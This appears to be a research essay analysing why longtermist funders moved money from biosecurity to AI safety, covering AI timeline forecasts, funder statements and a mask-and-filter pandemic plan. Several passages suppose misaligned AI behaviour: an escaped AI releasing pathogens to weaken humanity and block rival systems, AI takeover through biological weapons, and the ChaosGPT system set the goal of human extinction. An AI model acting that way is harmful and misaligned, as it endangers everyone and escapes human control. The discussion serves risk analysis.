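AI's ratings had been climbing since 2015, so developments that began in 2023 might have sped up the rise but cannot explain all of it. Biosecurity's ratings began to fall some time between the end of 2022 and 2024. Coefficient Giving's funding ratio had already reached 5.6 to 1 in 2024, so events in 2025 or 2026 cannot have produced it, though they could explain why both budgets then grew so quickly.

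The cause must also have affected AI and biosecurity differently, either by helping AI more or by holding biosecurity back. Coefficient Giving doubled both budgets in 2025, which left the balance between the two fields almost unchanged, so whatever led to that increase explains little of the shift towards AI. Similarly, more money for longtermism in general does not explain the shift unless something also steered the new money to AI.

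Lastly, a cause has to be large enough. Between about 2019 and 2024, AI funding grew by a factor of roughly four to six relative to biosecurity funding, depending on which starting ratio is right. Small donors cannot account for that. If SFF had given its entire 2024 AI budget to biosecurity, the combined ratio for SFF and Coefficient Giving would have fallen only from about 6 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. No single cause has to explain all of the growth, though, because such effects multiply. Two causes that each doubled AI's funding relative to biosecurity would together quadruple it.

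## Shorter AI timelines

AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Between 2020 and 2026 almost everyone who publishes such estimates brought them forward, sometimes by decades. Both 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving have cited shorter timelines as a reason to do more about AI. This is unusually direct evidence that shorter timelines helped cause the shift in priorities, but they said this in 2025 and 2026, when AI funding had already pulled far ahead of biosecurity funding.

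### Why a nearer date makes AI work more urgent

A donor in 2020 who expected transformative AI in 2070 could reasonably have saved their money or spent it on pandemics, which could strike in any year. Most of the people who would have to make the AI safe had not started their careers, and some had not been born. Unlike the donor, they would know what the systems looked like, and research funded in 2020 might concern methods that engineers would have abandoned by then.

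If the donor comes to expect transformative AI in 2032 instead, the danger falls within the careers of people choosing jobs today and the span of a few grants. Nobody will have decades to train a larger and better-informed field, so the people available now will have to do more of the work. Early choices may also be hard to undo. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* argued that people have a window to influence the technology before laws and norms settle.

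Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually and carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe whenever it does. If the chance of it arriving within ten years rises from 10% to 50%, the risk from AI over those ten years rises from 1% to 5%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.33% per decade. The risk from AI over the next decade therefore rises from three times the risk from engineered pandemics to fifteen times.

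The total risk from AI has not changed, though. It was 10% before and it is still 10%, but more of it now comes early. How much this adds to the value of AI work depends on how useful today's work would be if AI arrived late. Let a piece of work be worth 1 if transformative AI arrives within ten years and *w* if it arrives later, and let *p* be the chance that it arrives within ten years:

expected value of today's work = p + (1 − p) × w

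| Value of today's work if AI arrives late (*w*) | Expected value when *p* is 10% | Expected value when *p* is 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

The value of AI work rises fivefold only if work done today is worthless when AI arrives late. Funders who paid for AI safety research in the 2010s, when most forecasts put advanced AI far off, presumably thought it would keep some of its value. If it keeps a fifth of its value when AI arrives late, the value of AI work roughly doubles instead. With logarithmic returns, the best ratio of AI to biosecurity spending would also roughly double, provided the value of biosecurity work stays the same.

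Shorter timelines can also make some AI work less useful, because it would finish too late. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not finish before 2031, so someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 has little reason to fund the doctorate. The earlier example leaves this out because it holds everything else fixed.

### How the forecasts moved from 2020 to 2024

Many forecasters predict the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) rather than transformative AI. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, but forecasters' definitions differ a good deal, so it is safer to follow one forecast over time than to compare different forecasts.

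Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computation to guess how large a transformative model would need to be and how much computation training it would take. She then projected improvements in algorithms, falling computing prices and growing budgets to estimate when someone could afford to train it. She posted the report in September 2020, three months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that wrote far more fluent text than its predecessors. She estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050.

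In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra shortened her estimates considerably, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Her main reason was that she no longer thought AI would have to do nearly all scientific work. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on several tests. She described the change as gradual, and she made it before the release of ChatGPT.

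AI researchers shortened their timelines later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports surveys that asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date given for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in autumn 2023. The estimate fell by 13 years in one year after barely moving in the previous six, which strongly suggests that ChatGPT and the other releases between the last two surveys caused the change. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

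The dates are much less reliable than the direction of the change. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, researchers put the 50% date at 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, became only one year earlier on average. But even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

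Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, recorded changes in AI timelines almost weekly. One of its questions concerns "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and play a difficult video game. Another concerns a system with more advanced abilities, including robotic skills.

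| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022, after ChatGPT | October 2027 | – |
| 24 March 2023, after GPT-4 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

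The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the starting point of 2050. The forecast date for weakly general AI fell sharply in 2020, then rose most of the way back over the following year. A reader of Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) wondered whether forecasters had lengthened their timelines because OpenAI had not announced a successor to GPT-3. GPT-3 seems to have shortened their timelines only temporarily.

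The Metaculus forecast fell most sharply in April 2022, from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. Three releases coincided with the drop: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model indicating that developers had been using their computing power inefficiently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander found the reaction odd. He could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade, yet the forecast time remaining had halved after these three. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, where the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had just written that AI would probably kill everyone, and Alexander worried that an insular group was spreading its own alarm.

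The number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in a month, so newcomers with short timelines could account for part of the fall even if nobody revised an earlier forecast. It is also uncertain whether the April releases started the fall. One reader of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) saw a turning point around December 2021 in a plot of the stricter forecast, although another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month.

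ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027, according to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). That was at most about a year earlier than they had expected in October 2022, and most of the drop in the forecast came before ChatGPT's release. The forecast for a stricter definition of general AI moved more, from 2040 in October 2022 to about 2033 in March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

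Forecasters with good records on other subjects disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 superforecasters, who have strong records on political questions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In early 2023, Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Its previous estimate had been 32% within 20 years, but Samotsvety (2023) warned that members who thought AI important might have been more likely to take part. 80,000 Hours concluded that no group's forecasts were especially reliable, but every group had shortened its timelines.

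### The forecasts of 2026

By 2026, forecasts of AI progress had more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had overestimated progress, and they had done so only slightly.

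The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its timelines several times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

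Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

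Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, but he worries that some people are now overreacting. Before the METR report, forecasters on Metaculus had expected general AI in November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. Their date for weakly general AI was almost the same as it had been in December 2022.

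### Decisions that people explained by timelines

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI. The main reason it gave was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also said that relatively little work had gone into reducing the risks, and that it was well placed to bring in more people while they could still affect the outcome.

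Biosecurity lost career support as a result of the change. 80,000 Hours would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI, and would set a higher bar for listing non-AI jobs and a much higher one for writing about non-AI topics. Its old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently. It accepted that other fields would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else might start an organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. It would still cover biological risks where AI made them worse.

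One reader objected that newer projects could not quickly replace an organisation with thirteen years of work and reputation behind it. The reader argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, biosecurity experts needed to start building defences at once, whether or not they saw their work as connected to AI. A staff member replied that biosecurity remained very important, but that the website did not convey how urgent AI had become, and that 80,000 Hours' next efforts would do the most good there. 80,000 Hours, which many people rely on for career advice, thus withdrew effort from biosecurity because it expected AGI soon. Nobody has measured how many people chose a different job as a result.

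Coefficient Giving gave its explanation a year later in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. He was glad that colleagues worked on risks from AI, but he doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow, and each year it had not. By March 2026 he was struck that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had, and he had come to see fast progress as the default. He acknowledged in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

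Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving's leaders had been paying more attention to short timelines "in recent months". Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare for them, but its AI funding as a whole was still spread across different possible futures. He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

Planned funding rose to a total of over $1 billion. In September, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gave shorter timelines as the first reason to hurry, citing rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue, and daily use of AI tools. The other reason, an expected increase in new donors, applies equally to biosecurity. The grantmaker also thought most of the AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

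### Opinion moved after ChatGPT, but money is harder to date

Biosecurity's standing rose after GPT-3's release, which suggests that GPT-3 did not persuade longtermists to leave biosecurity for AI in 2021 or 2022. EA members gave biosecurity its highest average rating in the survey of November and December 2022, about level with AI's. By then Metaculus forecasters had already moved weakly general AI from the 2040s to the late 2020s, and Cotra had published her revision. Most members either had not yet absorbed the new forecasts or did not see them as a reason to rate biosecurity lower.

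ChatGPT appeared while that survey was running, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The gap in members' ratings opened between then and 2024, and AI researchers brought their forecasts forward by 13 years at about the same time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are therefore much more likely than GPT-3 to have moved opinion. They may have done so in ways other than shortening timelines, since they also made AI familiar and its risks easier to imagine. AI's ratings had already been rising since 2015.

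80,000 Hours' announcement and both of Coefficient Giving's statements came after Coefficient Giving's funding ratio had reached 5.6 to 1, so they are evidence about why effort on AI kept growing, not about how the funding gap first opened.

In 2022, Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory favour spending more on AI relative to areas such as biosecurity. She said they had changed nothing in practice, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and mainly lacked the capacity to find and assess grants.

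Berger's account of 2025 suggests that research opportunities also influenced when the money went out. Technical AI safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, an increase that would account for about three-fifths of that year's growth in the AI total. He said better AI systems had made safety experiments more tractable, leaving the field limited mainly by money and talent. Faster progress therefore helped AI safety both by shortening timelines and, separately, by giving researchers more to experiment on.

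Shorter timelines may also have had too small an effect to explain the shift in funding. Cotra's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That would make AI work at most 2.3 times as valuable, and only 1.5 times if today's work keeps a fifth of its value when transformative AI arrives after 2036. AI funding grew four- to sixfold relative to biosecurity funding. Timelines had probably shortened further by 2024, but even the jump from 10% to 50% would make AI work five times as valuable only if today's work kept none of its value after a late arrival.

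The growth is easier to explain if AI spending in 2019 was lower than funders wanted. Leaders polled in 2020 wanted about three times as much for AI as for biosecurity. Shorter timelines would then need to raise that ratio by a factor of only 1.8 to reach 5.6. The worked example gives that much if today's work keeps less than about 30% of its value when AI arrives late. The fit is only rough, because the leaders were dividing staff as well as money and their poll did not set Open Philanthropy's budget. But it suggests that part of the growth came from funders moving toward a split they already preferred.

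### Whether the reasons came before the decisions

Short timelines may also have given 80,000 Hours a respectable reason to do what it had long preferred. It had ranked AI top since 2016, many of its staff already thought AI the most important problem, and its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI. Cotra similarly wrote that most of the people around her believed in short timelines, and that the belief probably helped many of them justify having staked their careers on AI.

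Berger is the best counterexample. His career had been in global health, so short timelines did not make his earlier choices look better, and he admitted that colleagues he had doubted had predicted better than he had. As a chief executive with a growing AI budget, he does have some reason to tell such a story, particularly when his largest donor is eager to give faster. But he dated the change to the year before March 2026, and especially to the last couple of months of that period, so his account is good evidence about the growth in 2026 but almost no evidence about the gap in 2024.

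80,000 Hours also seems to have changed its beliefs about timelines before its plans. Its staff thanked people in EA for pressing them to ask whether their plans matched what they already believed.

If timelines drive decisions, longer timelines should reverse them. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" in its announcement to "within the next decade" because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept the strategy. This is weak evidence either way, since a delay of a few years leaves most of the argument for urgency in place. A 15-year lengthening, like the one on Metaculus between August 2020 and October 2021, would be a much better test, but none of these forecasts has lengthened by nearly that much since.

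## Whether transformative AI limits the value of biosecurity work

Shorter AI timelines may also have made biosecurity look less valuable. If transformative AI will soon either solve the problem of pandemics or make it irrelevant, then work on pandemics protects people only until that AI arrives. On this argument, biosecurity would be worth less even if AI work were worth no more than before, whereas the case for urgency in AI safety does not change the value of biosecurity.

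It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive soon.
2. If it goes well, it will supply far better defences against pandemics than people can build today.
3. If it goes badly, biosecurity will no longer matter, because AI will have killed or disempowered everyone anyway.
4. Biosecurity work therefore buys safety only for the years until transformative AI.

### Who has made the argument

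Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave the clearest statement of the whole argument in August 2025, when he interviewed Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, and asked him to respond to it. Wiblin said he had heard people argue that it was "a bit silly to be working on bio" for anyone who expects very powerful AGI soon. On this view, an AGI that shared human goals would develop better technology and a better plan, while one that wanted to kill everybody could release ten diseases in quick succession and overwhelm any defence.

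Parts of the argument had appeared years earlier. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, Shulman (2020) argued that cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers and sterilisation could eventually end the danger. He wrote that if one expects advanced AI this century, "the possible time window for serious biorisk is limited". The window opens when somebody can make a catastrophic weapon and closes once societies have deployed reliable countermeasures. He thought humanity would probably get through it safely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) put the second premise more strongly, claiming that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks".

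Neither work told anyone to leave biosecurity, but *Longtermists should work on AI*, by Siméon Campos and Ace, came closer. It advised that even most longtermists with a background in biology should work on AI if they wanted to do the most good. The ideas were Campos's, and his main reason was that he considered human extinction from a pandemic very unlikely, partly because he thought about 1,000 survivors might be enough for the species to continue. He also expected any such risk to fall mostly in the second half of the century and transformative AI to arrive within a few decades, so AI would come before most of the biological risk.

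### What a shorter window does to the numbers

The argument amounts to a simple formula, with value measured in percentage points of existential risk avoided:

value of biosecurity work = (yearly risk × share removed × years until transformative AI) + value that lasts beyond it

Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1%, a programme removes a fifth of it, and nothing lasts beyond transformative AI. If transformative AI is 40 years away, the programme avoids 0.8 percentage points of risk. If it is 8 years away, the programme avoids 0.16 points, a fifth as much. (Multiplying by years slightly overstates the longer case, because humanity can only be destroyed once. The exact figure is 0.77.)

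A fivefold rise in the yearly risk would cancel the loss. At 0.5% a year, removing a fifth of the risk for 8 years again avoids 0.8 percentage points. Whether AI is raising the yearly risk is a separate question, but proponents of the argument can't simply assume that AI will transform the world within 8 years and that biotechnology will be no more dangerous in the meantime.

Multiplying by years also assumes that biological risk is what Bostrom called a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines this as a risk that comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there, like an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of superintelligent AI, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. Natural pandemics are a state risk. Engineered ones are harder to classify, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential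 Risk?* groups synthetic biology with the step risks because the danger arrives with a new technology. If AI compresses forty years of biotechnology into eight, people may face much the same dangerous step sooner, in which case counting calendar years would make the danger look five times smaller than it is.

Uncertainty about timelines weakens the argument too. The formula uses the average number of years until transformative AI, which can be much higher than the most likely number. Someone who gives even odds to 8 years and 40 years should expect 24 years of protection, worth 0.48 points. They lose 40% of the original value, compared with 80% for someone who is sure of 8 years.

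Donors also risk counting short timelines twice if they start from Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 1–3% existential risk from biology and then mark biosecurity down because AI is coming soon. Cotra took that estimate largely from Snyder-Beattie. She said that he expects superintelligent AI about as soon as she does, and that his figure already takes this into account.

Surviving a short period of danger is also worth more than surviving one year of a permanent danger. Shulman gave the example of a permanent 0.05% yearly risk of extinction, which would limit a civilisation's life expectancy to about 2,000 years. If the risk eventually falls to almost nothing, life expectancy after that could be trillions of years, so averting extinction now saves a much longer future. Biosecurity can therefore remain important to a longtermist even if transformative AI makes it less valuable relative to AI safety.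 The longer future doesn't favour biosecurity over AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would destroy it too.

### Whether good AI would bring defences quickly

Shulman's own cost estimates give reason to doubt that safety would soon follow transformative AI. He considered building homes and workplaces to the standard of the most secure biological laboratories, where workers wear pressurised suits and powerful filters clean the air. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot. At that price, even 100 square feet per person, roughly his figure for housing in India, would cost $70,000 to $120,000. Mass production might cut the price severalfold, but he guessed that with today's technology some rich countries could manage it only with years of warning and a mobilisation like that of the Second World War.

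Shulman argued that advanced AI and robotics could raise wealth by orders of magnitude, and that people that rich might build such protection in advance, even if only for the cleaner air. But they would have to become rich before they could put up the buildings.

Snyder-Beattie made a similar reply to Wiblin about simpler defences: masks, air filters and chemicals. He argued that AI helps more with information than with manufacturing, especially early on, so a hostile AI might design a whole arsenal of pathogens before a friendly and more intelligent one could get enough masks made. Wiblin imagined asking a superintelligent AI for a plan and being told that people should obviously wear masks. Snyder-Beattie added that the AI would also say it wished the masks had been made.

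The imbalance is probably smaller than that exchange implies, because an attacker also needs physical resources. Snyder-Beattie said that terrorists with instructions from an AI would still need the materials, which aren't trivial to get. Some imbalance remains, though, because a factory that supplies a country has to do far more than a laboratory that makes one pathogen.

The window in the formula should therefore end when defences are in place, which may be some time after transformative AI arrives. Suppose it arrives in 8 years and deploying defences takes another 4, during which the yearly risk is 0.5% because anyone can use very capable AI. Removing a fifth of the risk avoids 0.16 percentage points before transformative AI and 0.4 in the 4 years after it. The total of 0.56 is 70% of the value with a 40-year window. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a few high-risk years at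 the end can matter more than all the years before them.

### Whether biosecurity matters if AI goes badly

The third premise is most plausible for an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity in any way it liked. Snyder-Beattie asked Wiblin to imagine a weaker AI that has escaped from its developer but expects other companies to build more powerful systems soon. It might release pathogens to weaken humanity and prevent those rival systems from being built, even with a small chance of success, provided that it could keep itself running afterwards. Good defences would make this gamble less attractive, and might save people if the AI tried it anyway.

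There may also be many AI systems with different goals, or people who deliberately give an AI a destructive goal. Soon after GPT-4 came out, someone set up a system called ChaosGPT and told it to cause human extinction. It failed, but Snyder-Beattie took it as evidence that we shouldn't assume nobody will try.

Cotra guessed that the 1–3% estimate includes people who use AI to make weapons but leaves out misaligned AI that uses biology to try to take over. She thought comparing it with her 20–30% for AI therefore favours AI, but not hugely, because biological weapons are only one route to a takeover.

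Even a small overlap could matter next to the figures above. If the existential risk from AI is 25%, and one in twenty of those catastrophes depends on a biological attack that defences could stop, the overlap is 1.25 percentage points of risk. Removing a fifth of that avoids 0.25 points, more than the 0.16 points that the same programme avoids in its 8 years. Nobody has good evidence for the one-in-twenty figure. It would have to exclude every case in which the AI could switch to another weapon, and Snyder-Beattie conceded that an AI might combine pathogens with cyberattacks or drones.

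A pandemic could also change how the arrival of AI goes. One reader of *Longtermists should work on AI* objected that people have to survive until AGI to benefit from it, and that even a catastrophe short of extinction would affect whether, when and how they build it. Campos accepted the second point but thought avoiding death from AGI mattered more.

Such disruption would not obviously make AI more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each extra year of safety research before superintelligence removes about one percentage point of AI risk, ten times the yearly biological risk in the example. On that guess, a disaster that delayed AI but left safety researchers able to work might reduce the risk from AI. But a severe pandemic would probably interrupt their work too, and the paper lists war among the things that could make AI more dangerous. Governments may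 also supervise AI companies less carefully during an emergency. This reply to the argument is plausible, but the effect is hard to quantify, and even its direction is uncertain.

### Slow projects lose the most

The formula so far assumes that protection starts at once. A project that takes several years to finish protects nobody in the meantime, and a short window leaves it little time to be useful afterwards. This table uses the same 0.1% yearly risk and the same one-fifth reduction, with no value after transformative AI:

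| Years needed to build | Risk avoided if transformative AI is 40 years away | Risk avoided if it is 8 years away | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 points | 0.16 points | 5 times |
| 2 | 0.76 points | 0.12 points | 6 times |
| 5 | 0.70 points | 0.06 points | 12 times |
| 10 | 0.60 points | 0 | All of it |

If transformative AI is 40 years away, a project that takes ten years to complete is worth three-quarters as much as one completed immediately, and a funder can reasonably choose it if it is somewhat cheaper or more thorough. If transformative AI is 8 years away, the same project is worth nothing unless it still helps afterward. Shulman's proposal for constant genetic monitoring has this problem, because he expected many countries to have the capacity by 2050 if sequencing prices kept falling. That is decades too late for someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s.

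Someone who accepts the argument therefore has a stronger reason to change which biosecurity projects they fund than to stop funding biosecurity. Basic research and long training programmes look much less valuable, but stockpiles that can be ready in two years keep most of their value.

### A plan for a short deadline

Snyder-Beattie's own programme fits this description. He set it out in the interview and in *The Four Pillars*, an October 2025 post. Its first three parts are meant to keep people alive and essential services running while scientists work on the fourth, a cure. He thought the first three might achieve widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

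| Part | Main measures | Target | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators for essential workers | 30 million in the US by the end of 2027 | Under $500 million |
| Hardened buildings | Filters, germ-killing vapours, ultraviolet light | Ordinary people can convert a building within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Sequencing of all genetic material in samples such as wastewater | Warning a month before most people are infected | Under about $100 million a year |
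| Rapid countermeasures | Vaccines, antibiotics and antivirals made after the threat appears | No date | No estimate |

The plan relies on physical limits that every pathogen faces. A designer can alter a virus to get around a vaccine, but the virus still has to enter someone's body, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect. The plan's respirators are elastomeric, with a flexible, rubber-like facepiece that seals against the skin. They typically filter out at least 99% of particles, a 100-fold reduction. If the respirators also filter exhaled air, transmission between two wearers falls 10,000-fold, which Snyder-Beattie thinks might stop even the most contagious disease possible.

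A mask lasts about six months in use without new filters, and about 20 years in storage. The studies he cites suggest that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would probably be enough to keep power, water and hospitals going while everyone else stays at home.

The $500 million budget for 30 million masks depends on a price of about $17 each, below the roughly $20 to $80 that the post lists for elastomeric respirators. At $50 each, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion, more than the budget for the whole plan. Some manufacturers outside the US already claim to make them for less than $5. In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Snyder-Beattie estimated that 30 million masks would cost $300 million at $10 each, and perhaps $150 million if the price falls further. A $10 mask that can be stored for 20 years costs 50 cents per person per year.

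People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean rooms. Keeping a room clean is fairly easy if a disease spreads only from person to person, since people can stay apart, but much harder if the pathogen lives in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which most immune systems might fail to recognise. To deal with such pathogens, the plan proposes vapours such as triethylene glycol, which American industry already produces in large quantities, and air filters that people could improvise from household insulation and furnace fans. The aim is to reduce airborne pathogens by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, though nobody had yet shown that untrained people could do this.

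Detection is also well short of its target. If infections double every three days, a system has to detect the pathogen when about 0.1% of people have caught it to give a month's warning before half the population has. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the best current programme would be able to detect one at about 1%, which he called "not very good". At that growth rate, this would give about two and a half weeks' warning.

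The fourth part has no deadline because new medicines take a long time to develop. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and even vaccine developers' current target of 100 days may be too long, since Snyder-Beattie said that the Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. He hopes that future AI will design antibiotics and antivirals for a new pathogen very quickly, but did not think this would be possible within two and a half years. The plan therefore accepts part of the second premise, that AI may well supply the cure, and relies on masks and filters to keep people alive until then.

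Wiblin said that Snyder-Beattie's team thought the whole plan could reduce the risk by at least half. Snyder-Beattie and Alley's earlier list of proposals, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, estimated that most of the individual projects could each remove more than about 1% of catastrophic biological risk. If the new plan takes two years to build and then halves a yearly risk of 0.1%, it avoids 0.3 percentage points of risk by the time transformative AI arrives in year 8. That is nearly twice the 0.16 points in the original example, despite the late start. The result depends heavily on the estimate of one half, which comes from the people who designed the plan.

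Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that much remained untested. He had not yet worn one of the respirators for a full working week. The plan assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the first attack, and it could fail if a nuclear war came first or if crops died as well as people. When Wiblin asked whether AI had set the two-and-a-half-year schedule, Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly" and added that he had also chosen it because he thought it could be done.

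The first three parts of the plan would cost around $750 million between October 2025 and the end of 2027, at the upper ends of the estimates. Coefficient Giving spent $65 million on all its biosecurity work in 2025, and Snyder-Beattie said that August that most of the budget went on preventing attacks rather than surviving them. The plan is cheap for a government, but it would need much more money than longtermists had ever given to biosecurity.

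### Whether the argument moved anyone

The argument could have had a substantial effect if funders had applied it. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 30 years away to about 18. On the formula alone, this cuts the value of biosecurity work by 40%. With logarithmic returns, the best ratio of AI to biosecurity spending would rise by a factor of about 1.7. The shorter timeline also made AI work about 1.5 times as valuable, if work done today keeps a fifth of its value when AI arrives late. Together, the two effects would raise the best ratio by a factor of about 2.5. The actual ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rose by a factor of four to six.

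But Cotra wrote at the time that her new timelines had changed nothing in practice, and there is very little evidence that anyone else left biosecurity for this reason. Campos and Ace relied mostly on low estimates of biological risk. When 80,000 Hours turned to AI in 2025, it cited the urgency of AI, not the prospect that biosecurity work would soon lose its value. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post urging more people to work on biological risks, suggests that people moved into AI partly because the work has higher status and is good for their careers. That is one writer's impression, but those motives could have drawn people to AI even if nobody had calculated how long biosecurity work would stay useful.

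Most of the reasoning was also available long before funding shifted toward AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the risk of creating it. Yet Open Philanthropy gave AI and biosecurity similar amounts for several years after that. By 2024, only the expected number of years until transformative AI had changed, and the grant records would not show a private judgement about that.

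The argument more likely reassured people who had already chosen AI than persuaded many to choose it. Snyder-Beattie and Cotra both expect transformative AI soon and still want more people in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving also kept increasing its biosecurity spending even as its leaders came to expect transformative AI sooner. If they had thought AI would soon make the work pointless, they would have had good reason to cut that spending.

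## How much biological risk now depends on AI

AI could make biosecurity work more valuable by making engineered pandemics more likely. But if most of the remaining biological risk depends on AI, AI safety work may be the best way to reduce it. That could give people a reason to leave biosecurity even if they are as worried about pandemics as before.

This follows only if AI accounts for most of the risk and AI safety work reduces that risk better than masks, air filters and other biosecurity measures do.

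AI could add to biological risk in three ways. Language models could coach untrained people through making a known pathogen. Specialised design tools could help trained scientists make something worse than anything in nature. AI systems could also attempt an attack on their own. Researchers have run controlled trials of language models, but the evidence on design tools comes from a few demonstrations, and concern about autonomous AI still rests mostly on argument.

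### Language models and people without training

The first studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly asked people to write plans, and AI seemed to help very little. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, 12 teams each spent 80 hours planning a hypothetical attack, according to *Bioweapons*, a research summary. Teams with a language model did not write significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and the gains were less than one point out of ten and not statistically significant. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and called it nascent and often speculative. These early results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

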